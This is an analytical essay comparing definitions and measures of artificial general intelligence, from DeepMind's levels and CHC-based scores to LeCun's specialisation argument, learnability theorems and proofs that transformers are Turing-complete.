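In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. Their *Levels of AGI* compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
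|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

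A system is general if it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To count as "competent AGI", it has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks, and it may be far better on some. Morris and colleagues considered this level the closest to what many people had meant by AGI. They put ChatGPT and similar models of 2023 one level lower, at "emerging AGI".

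This scheme improves on a single yes-or-no threshold, and it explains how Deep Blue could excel at chess without being general. But "most" is as vague here as in OpenAI's charter, and as Scientific American points out, the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to measure human skill.

The breadth scale also has only two values. In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five grades of generality for AI agents, from systems that do one specialised task to those that cover the range of human cognitive tasks. They grade an agent's autonomy, effectiveness and the complexity of its goals separately, so their scheme can describe a system that can discuss nearly anything but does little without being asked. A single scale of intelligence would obscure that difference.

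### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to break this definition into specific tasks. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

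Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and arrange the rest into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent. They published these scores:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
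| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
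| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The totals combine very uneven scores for different abilities. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, but like GPT-4 it scores zero for storing new memories and for avoiding invented facts. Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of a later model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores, so 57 per cent is more than a year out of date as a measure of the best AI.

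The score of zero for memory storage depends on what counts as memory. In 2025 people already compensated for missing long-term memory by putting whole documents into a model's context window, the text it can work with at one time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that the workarounds hide the lack of a memory that changes with experience, and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

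Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people, not whether they can compensate for missing ones. They therefore distinguish between an assistant that remembers last week's meeting and one that looks up its notes, although an employer might not care as long as the assistant is reliable. They describe their definition as one of human-level AI, but requiring the same underlying abilities makes it partly a definition of human-like AI.

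### How much one zero should count

Because the total is an average, a system with perfect marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent.

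Changing the weights hardly solves this. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other domains' weights were cut equally, GPT-5's total would fall only from 57 to about 51 per cent. Merging storage and retrieval into one domain, as some older versions of the theory do, would raise it to about 61. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about the definition as a whole. Because the theory comes from outside AI, people can't redraw the domains to suit a verdict, but they still have to choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the scores.

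Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes how the scores combine. He uses a family of averages:

```
AGI_p = ( (s1^p + s2^p + ... + sn^p) / n )^(1/p)
```

Here s1 to sn are the scores in the n domains, each out of 100, and lowering p reduces how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean. For scores of 90 and 10, these averages are 50, 30 and 18.

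Fourati's final score is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24. He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58 per cent, one point above the published total. A small improvement in the weakest domain can make a large difference. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would increase from 16 per cent to more than 50.

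This captures the idea that a general system shouldn't have disastrous gaps, but the exact figures are not very reliable. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's score of 16 per cent depends on the number he chose. If he had set the minimum score at 0.1 per cent, GPT-5 would have scored about 31 per cent.

Fourati also supports the measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because the two scales measure different things and models have since scored above 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The profile is more informative than either total.

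### Tests made for people

Psychologists developed these tests for people, and the results may mean something else for a machine. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer much about what else that person can do. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with the same score won't necessarily be able to do those other things, because such exams can't show whether it is applying a flexible ability or repeating its training data.

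Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why intelligence can be inferred from skill in people. Wang equates intelligence with the ability to learn, defined as how fast skill grows. People begin life with roughly similar abilities, so someone who has a lot of skill at 20 has usually learned quickly. A program can start with any level of skill. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic from its first day and never improves, so its score is not evidence of its ability to learn. Wang adds that testing a robot on human problems would be pointless if its sensors and body were completely different from ours.

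The theory's statistical basis is similarly limited, because its ten domains reflect how abilities group together in people, and nobody has shown that machine abilities form the same groups. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. A person who, like GPT-5, got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage would be extraordinary.

The best reply is that Hendrycks and colleagues can test abilities directly, without inferring a hidden trait. A system that can't recall yesterday's story lacks that ability, whatever the test was originally for. Their list also includes some of the learning that Wang considers essential, such as storing new information and working out an unstated rule from feedback. They describe tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, and recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers. They also cite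 studies in which many abilities of AI systems improve together as more computing power is used in training, so machine abilities are at least partly related.

This reply works well for the individual abilities but does less to justify adding them up, because the choice of ten domains and the meaning of their total still come from research on people.

Google DeepMind's own framework of 2026 has a similar structure. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay in Chinese on what would count as the arrival of AGI, mentions that the company now assesses AGI along ten cognitive dimensions. These include perception, learning, memory, reasoning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. The protocol has three steps:

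1. Test the AI system on a range of tasks for each ability, using questions kept out of public view so that developers can't train on them.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults.
3. Find where the system's result falls in the distribution of human results for each ability.

A system's profile shows what percentage of the adults it outperforms on each ability, such as 80 per cent on attention and 15 per cent on learning. This fills one of the gaps in *Levels of AGI*, because the human standard comes from measuring people on the same tasks. The comparison doesn't prove that a task measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

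### Which people?

A representative sample of adults is only one possible standard. Legg sets the minimum for AGI at what people can typically do, while *Levels of AGI* compares systems with people who have the relevant skill. Sarma and colleagues describe a much higher standard from recent forecasting models, in which AI must match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An even higher standard would require a system to do everything that all people together can do. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this standard because no individual has everyone's knowledge and skills.

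Translation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a test of translating contracts from Portuguese into English is marked out of 100, and an AI system scores 85. The human scores here are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

| Human standard | Score to match | Does the system match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult in the world | 5 | Yes |
| Median professional translator of Portuguese | 80 | Yes |
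| Best translator of Portuguese | 97 | No |
| All people together | 97, and similar scores in thousands of other languages | No |

If the system scored 60 instead, it would still be far better than the average adult, who knows no Portuguese, but worse than the median professional. Comparison with the average adult makes almost any specialised skill look superhuman. The choice between the average adult and the median skilled adult makes little difference for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, because the two groups perform almost equally well.

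A definition can name one group of people but set its pass mark by another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not someone who just has a degree. Many graduates would struggle with the calculus questions or with judging musical notes. The published table includes scores for two AI models but no people, so we don't know how far below 100 per cent a typical graduate would be.

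## The view that neither people nor machines are generally intelligent

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence isn't general, though definitions of AGI that compare machines with people usually assume it is. He sees people as specialists in the tasks that mattered to their ancestors, and expects the most useful machines to be specialists too.

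### LeCun's case against human generality

In a talk in Paris in February 2025, LeCun called AGI a misnomer and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On a podcast that December, he said "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that people feel general only because they don't notice the problems they can't solve.

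LeCun's favourite example is chess. A player has to explore a tree of moves and replies, but people lack the speed and memory to explore much of it. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking two moves ahead for each side gives 810,000 sequences. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus and other "intellectual" tasks decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

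LeCun has also argued for this view by counting the possible functions that answer yes or no to every image. Two black-or-white dots can form 4 images, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Five dots can form 32 images, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion functions. For an input of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, and the human visual system can compute only a minute fraction of them.

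The arithmetic is right, but by the same reasoning any finite system is specialized. All the programs that would fit on the world's computers could also compute only a minute fraction of those functions. Nearly all the functions we can't learn have no pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin for each image, and hardly anyone would want to learn one. Our limits are also easier to see than LeCun suggests. We know that computers beat us at chess and that bats navigate by echo, and mathematicians have described problems, like the halting problem, that no program can solve.

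### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and three colleagues (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) turn this position into a proposal for replacing AGI. They consider two reasons for calling people general. An educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly, and people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. They find both reasons circular, because we draw up the list of tasks by looking at what people do. Magnus Carlsen shows how far a person can adapt to chess, but a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write.

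They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and reject the best-known ones:

| Definition | Objection |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because human cognition isn't general |
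| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Not consistent, because Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not consistent, because it covers only some tasks, and not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a scale for comparing agents, and the objection to it wrongly assumes a target that agents must reach. One agent can have more universal intelligence than another even if neither does well in every environment. The complaints about consistency are mostly about the word "general", which rarely means "without exception" in ordinary English; a general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease.

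Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the new goal. A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure SAI by how fast the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call this capability general and don't want human performance as the benchmark.

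SAI is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. A "competent AGI" in Google DeepMind's scheme has to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, whereas SAI has to be able to surpass people at all tasks, including physical ones. SAI is also hard to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful", so their list of tasks is as open-ended as OpenAI's. Adaptability is also hard to compare. If one system learns accounting in one day and welding in nine, while another learns each in five, their average learning times are the same, and we can't say which is more adaptable without deciding which skill matters more.

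Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation because resources are limited. A system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins worse than a specialist would, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. But much of the history of machine learning is evidence against specialisation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how hand-made programs for particular tasks gave way to neural networks for particular kinds of data, and then to transformers, a single design that handles nearly all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for large systems that send each query to a specialised part, so the disagreement is smaller than their slogans suggest.

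They expect progress towards SAI to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and from world models, which predict how a situation will change. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

One of his reasons is that errors accumulate as a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The formula holds only if errors are independent and the model never corrects one. If the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had averaged one uncorrected error per million lines, its chance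 of being flawless would have been about 1 in 24 million. A model that can run a proof checker can find and fix its mistakes, so they need not accumulate.

### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis replied on the social network X to LeCun's podcast remarks, calling LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable" given unlimited time, memory and data. He added that the human brain and AI foundation models (large models adapted to many uses) are approximate Turing machines.

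Hassabis also used the chess example to support his own view. He said that Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time, but that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people are neither general nor universal in these senses. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but say it would make little difference if they were, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

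Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence is less clear than he suggests. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as success across all computable environments. If a general system can learn anything computable, it would eventually succeed in a very large share of those environments. The remaining difference is that Hassabis allows unlimited time, memory and data for learning.

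He did not think this theoretical ability amounted to AGI. At Davos a month later, according to Fortune (2026), he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 per cent, though not from models built exactly like today's, and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs.

### Running a program and learning one

A universal machine can run any program it is given. Learning from data is harder because the learner sees only part of a program's output and has to work out the rest.

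Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable predictor can learn to predict the output of every program, even with the unlimited time, memory and data that Hassabis allows.

The proof is short. Suppose a learner has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. It guesses 0 first and after that always expects the last digit to repeat. We can write a program that runs a copy of the learner and outputs the opposite of each guess:

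| Step | Learner's guess | Actual digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The learner is wrong every time, although the sequence just alternates. A better learner would notice the alternation, but a program could copy that learner and output the opposite of each guess. The copy learns in the same way as the original, so no amount of experience helps. Guessing at random doesn't help much either, because the program can compute which digit the learner is less likely to guess and output that one.

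In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Only an uncomputable prediction method can eventually detect every computable pattern. If brains and AI models are computable, Hassabis's claim is false as he worded it.

He could say that "data" includes instructions. Someone could tell the learner in the table that the digits alternate, and if it could follow instructions, it would get the rest right. In that sense a universal machine can learn anything computable, but so can a programmable calculator, since we can type in the program. Or he could say he meant the architecture, and that for every computable sequence, some setting of a large enough network might predict it. That is true of many architectures, but it doesn't explain how the network would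 find the right setting from examples.

Legg also showed that for any limit on complexity, some computable learner can learn every sequence below that limit. But the learner has to be roughly as complex as the limit, so an extremely general learner can't be simple. For example, to learn every sequence that a million-bit program can generate, a learner needs a program of about a million bits.

### The no free lunch theorem

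Both sides of the exchange appealed to the no free lunch theorem, which is about averages over all possible problems. Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either poisonous (1) or edible (0). A learner is told that the first two are poisonous and has to guess the third. The full set of labels is either 111 or 110. If we weight these possibilities equally, either guess is right half the time. The same is true whatever the first two labels are, so a careful method and a foolish one have the same average accuracy.

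In the 1990s Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved that every learner gets an average of 50 per cent of unseen cases right across all yes-or-no problems of any given size, if each problem is weighted equally. Under that weighting, the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the rest.

In real problems, the possible outcomes aren't equally likely. If mushrooms that grow together are usually of the same kind, 111 might have a probability of 90 per cent and 110 only 10 per cent. A learner that expects similar things to have similar labels will then be right nine times out of ten. It would do badly in a world where neighbouring mushrooms usually differed, but that doesn't affect how well it does in this one.

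Goldblum and colleagues make this point with Kolmogorov complexity. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of any given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, so a problem picked at random almost certainly has no pattern to learn. But real data usually have plenty of structure. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still found patterns that held for new data. GPT-3 and untrained language models with random connections were also more likely to produce simple sequences of numbers than complex ones.

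This is good evidence that one learner with a preference for simplicity can handle very different problems. The evidence probably makes the world look slightly more orderly than it is, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. A preference for simplicity is also still an assumption, and Sterkenburg notes that even the assumption that nature produces only computable patterns is hard to evaluate.

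Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a truly general system is impossible. They are right if "general" covers every conceivable problem. But they also argue that if a system spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each would approach zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share. Someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for every book, and proteins and laundry obey the same physics. It would take experiments to find out how much a system loses by learning to work with both, because the theorem doesn't determine this.

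### In what sense a person is universal

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can compute anything a Turing machine can, because anyone who can follow a table of rules can carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine by hand.

Without paper, a person has only the memory in their head, which is large but finite. Most people can repeat only about four or five random digits backwards, but with paper they could reverse a list of any length. Strictly speaking, neither an unaided brain nor a laptop is Turing-complete, because both have finite memory. Hassabis allows for this limit with the word "approximate", just as people ignore it when they call laptops universal.

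Someone who carried out one step per second, day and night for fifty years, would complete about 1.6 billion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in under two seconds. Following the table also takes no understanding of what it computes. The man in Searle's Chinese room, for example, is universal in this sense if he has enough paper. Legg's theorem still applies to a person with unlimited paper, because it already allows the learner unlimited memory.

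Hassabis's remark about inventing chess and aeroplanes is much better evidence of human generality than his remark about Turing machines. People have learned to do a vast number of things that evolution never prepared them for, but we know this from observing what they have done, and it doesn't follow from Turing universality. Thousands of people designed the 747 with the help of writing, mathematics and wind tunnels, so it is clearer evidence of how general people are collectively than individually.

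### General relative to what?

If no system can do everything, a claim that a system is general has to say which tasks it covers. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this into a formal definition:

```
AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)
```

Here A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and outside tools. To qualify, A must meet nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, learning within a task, applying old experience to new tasks, and accurately estimating its chance of success. Majumdar argues that without these details, the statement "A is AGI" is undefined rather than false.

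Two tasks are enough to prove that generality is relative. If a system is good at writing letters and bad at repairing taps, it can pass when μ contains only letters and must fail when μ contains only taps. Many announcements about AGI leave out which tasks are included.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in μ can make a system lose its AGI status, but the theorem doesn't show this for every system. Only a system already at its failure limit can lose its status through a tiny change. Suppose a system is allowed to fail on up to 5 per cent of tasks and fails on 2 per cent. It no longer qualifies if we move 6 per cent of the probability to a task it can't do, but if we move only 1 per cent, it fails on at most 3 per cent and still qualifies.

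The paper's last group of results concerns certification, which means determining whether a system meets the definition. No program can do this correctly for every possible system, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. This doesn't stop anyone from assessing a particular system. Programmers have proved that many individual sorting programs work, even though no program can determine this for every possible sorting program.

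The fact that general intelligence is relative isn't a good reason to give up the concept. We still call people tall, even though that depends on whom we compare them with. In practice people choose μ when they say "human-level", though Majumdar is right that this phrase alone doesn't specify the tasks, the people or the budget.

### Whether to drop the term

Other critics are more concerned with how people use the phrase than with whether general intelligence is possible. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives raise money and avoid accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state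 AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed. When people talk about the promise or threat of AGI, Hanna and Bender advise asking which social or political problems the speakers want to hide.

That is a sensible question to ask of anyone raising billions of dollars, but a word can serve its users' interests and still refer to something, as "cure for cancer" does in a fundraising letter. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. As a description of what the systems can accomplish, this was doubtful in 2025 and is much harder to defend now that language models have proved major theorems.

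*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with science. It describes six "traps" that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. For example, the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, so researchers don't discuss which goals they disagree about. Vague concepts also encourage bad experiments, because almost any result can seem to support a claim about "intelligence". And definitions that look purely technical can hide value judgements. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include universal intelligence among these definitions, and the trouble over its reference machine gives their view some support.

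They call another trap the "goal lottery", in which money, prestige or luck decides what researchers pursue. Examples are OpenAI's economic definition and the chase for benchmark records. They doubt that even Chollet's ARC puzzles do more good than harm, since the publicity encourages researchers to chase records. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital would do this if it bought a general-purpose model without deciding which tasks the model should do and how to check them. The sixth trap is excluding other disciplines and communities from setting goals.

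They propose pursuing many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They disagree with LeCun as well as Hassabis on this, because SAI would be another single goal for the whole field. Their advice is good for designing an experiment, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what happens when one system can do most of the things people do, since that question is about breadth and we would miss it by looking at each ability separately.

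Vagueness alone is a poor reason to drop the term "AGI", because something with a vague boundary can still be real. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, but a driver leaving Amsterdam for the Alps knows roughly which way to go and can tell that Innsbruck is in them. An exact boundary matters only when something depends on crossing it, as in a contract that changes when a company achieves AGI.

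This comparison answers the objection that the term is vague better than the objection that people use it to mean different things. Two drivers who disagree about where the Alps begin can still travel together, but if one of them means the Pyrenees, they have different destinations. Similarly, one definition of AGI requires a system to earn $100 billion in profit, and another requires it to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. The same system may meet both definitions, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

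## Language models proved Turing-complete, and what they could do

Demis Hassabis called AI models approximate Turing machines, and computer scientists have been proving more exact versions of that claim since 2019. These proofs help test whether Turing-completeness is enough for general intelligence. If it is, any language model proved Turing-complete should be generally intelligent.

### What transformers can compute

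Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process.

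Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló published the first proof that transformers are Turing-complete. In their construction, each new token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The tape isn't stored, so to find the symbol under the head, the transformer computes the head's position from all the moves so far, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step.

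Attention computes averages, so it gives the head's position divided by the number of steps. After a million steps, the values for two neighbouring squares differ by only a millionth. The proof therefore assumes exact fractions with no limit on their digits, whereas real models round every number to a fixed number of bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) counts the bits needed for such fractions as growing with the logarithm of the text's length. A million tokens would need about 20 bits, so the assumption is less demanding than it sounds.

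William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted these techniques to the type of transformer that language models use, with precision that grows only logarithmically. They found that the transformer's power depends on how many intermediate steps it writes before it answers. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) reports that a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with input length, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

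Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, then repeatedly swaps two of the cups. A transformer that has to answer immediately probably can't track the ball through arbitrarily many swaps, because it has a fixed number of layers. The task becomes easy if it writes down the ball's position after each swap. This result seems more relevant to intelligence than Turing-completeness, and it fits language models' progress on ARC-AGI-1 once they began to reason at length.

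### One model or a family of models

In these proofs, longer inputs need a model with higher precision. Li and Wang proved that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. They treat the window as a queue, dropping the oldest token whenever a new one arrives. One of Emil Post's machines computes with such a queue and is Turing-complete. The window only has to be about as long as the tape used by the Turing machine being simulated, but the transformer may have to write many more tokens. Ignoring constant factors, simulating a million steps on a thousand squares of tape takes a window of a thousand tokens, and the transformer may write up to a billion.

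Li and Wang suggest that such a transformer could achieve "a form of general reasoning ability" by running Leonid Levin's universal search. This method runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks whether any has solved the problem. In theory it is slower than the best program by only a constant factor, but that factor roughly doubles with every bit of the program's length. The same obstacle makes AIXItl impractical. The universal machine built from Magic cards could run the same search, so being able to run it is a poor reason to credit transformers with reasoning.

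*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt serves the same purpose as the machine description on the tape of Turing's universal machine, so someone still has to find the program.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many of these proofs are not about one model at all. If the window or the precision has to grow with the input, the proof describes a family of models, one for each length. A model in actual use has a fixed window and fixed precision. When the text outgrows the window, other software decides what the model sees next, and Cui and colleagues show how much depends on that software:

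| What happens when the text outgrows the window | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a short summary | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| The model reads from the front of the text and adds one token at the end per step | What a Turing machine can, with memory proportional to the input |
| The same, but the model may add two tokens per step | Everything a Turing machine can |
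| The model reads and writes an external memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

A system that relies on summaries can't always tell whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because some different strings will have the same summary. With a large context window, this limit may matter as little in practice as a laptop's finite memory. But how context is handled also affects what models achieve well within such limits. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved.

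Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with intermediate steps. Rounding makes the numbers that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and it turns very small attention weights into zero. Some difficulty remains even with unlimited precision, because changing one token has less effect as the text grows. In a two-layer transformer, the upper limit on this effect is 500 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand.

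This is compatible with Li and Wang's theorem, because Li and Wang adjust the position markers whenever they lengthen the window. Qiao and colleagues also prove that a system which runs such transformers in a loop, with a memory and simple tools, is Turing-complete.

### A universal machine run by Gemini

In most of these proofs, researchers choose the network's numbers by hand to suit the construction. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested a model that people were already using, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They proceeded in five steps:

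1. They took a very small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and 2 symbols, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had designed.
2. They translated it into a Lag system, a relative of Post's rewriting systems that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. Each rule reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols at the end, and deletes the first.
3. The translation gave 2,027 rules for 262 symbols. Each symbol combines the content of a tape square, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker that helps to move the head.
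4. They put the complete list of rules into Gemini's prompt, with each symbol written as a pair of tokens.
5. They gave Gemini the left-hand side of every rule in turn and checked its answer.

Schuurmans and colleagues experimented with the prompt until Gemini got all 2,027 right. They had removed the randomness from its answers, so it should give the same ones every time. A simple loop can then give Gemini the first two symbols of the string, add its answer to the end and move on by one symbol. This loop reproduces the universal machine on any input, given unlimited room for the string.

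In a simplified example, such rules move the head, marked with an asterisk, one place to the left. The rule copies the first symbol to the end, adding an asterisk if the second symbol has one. If the first symbol has the asterisk, the rule leaves it out of the copy.

```
a b c* d
b c* d a
c* d a b*
d a b* c
```

The mark has moved from c to b. Moving it to the right is much harder, because each rule depends only on a symbol and the one to its right, so information travels only to the left. To reach the symbol on its right, the mark has to travel left almost all the way round the string. The construction uses a fast and a slow signal, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the hands of a clock, to track where the mark should stop.

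This simulation is a good example of Perlis's tar pit, because it is possible but very slow. With n symbols in the string, a step to the left takes 2n rules and a step to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For 100 symbols, that is 200 rules for a step to the left and 980,400 for a step to the right. Gemini has to answer separately for each rule, so at one answer per second a single step to the right would take more than 11 days.

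### What Gemini contributed

At each step, Gemini finds a pair of symbols in a list and copies the entry next to it. A clerk with a printed table of 2,027 lines could do the same. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model, a simple table of short runs of symbols, is universal when it runs in the same kind of loop. The universality comes from the rules and the loop, and Gemini contributes reliable copying.

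Gemini 1.5 Pro could also summarise long documents and write short programs, but the proof doesn't explain either ability. Later models do far better on tests such as ARC-AGI-1, yet they can't be more universal than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so something other than universality must have improved.

Schuurmans and colleagues ended with what they called an extreme conjecture, that training doesn't teach a language model to compute because a network with random numbers in place of trained ones is almost certainly universal already. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found good evidence for this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They first reduced the system to 1,857 rules for 249 symbols and found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 applied every rule correctly. Then they froze untrained networks in their random state and trained an encoder and a decoder around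 each one. The encoder turns the symbols into inputs, and the decoder turns the outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size that depended on the architecture, the frozen networks got every rule right. This worked for both transformers and recurrent networks, an older design.

The experiment did involve training, because Lewandowski and colleagues fitted the encoder and decoder to those same 1,857 rules. Still, an untrained language model that writes gibberish is as universal as Llama 4 when given the right codebook, which makes it a clear example of universality without intelligence.

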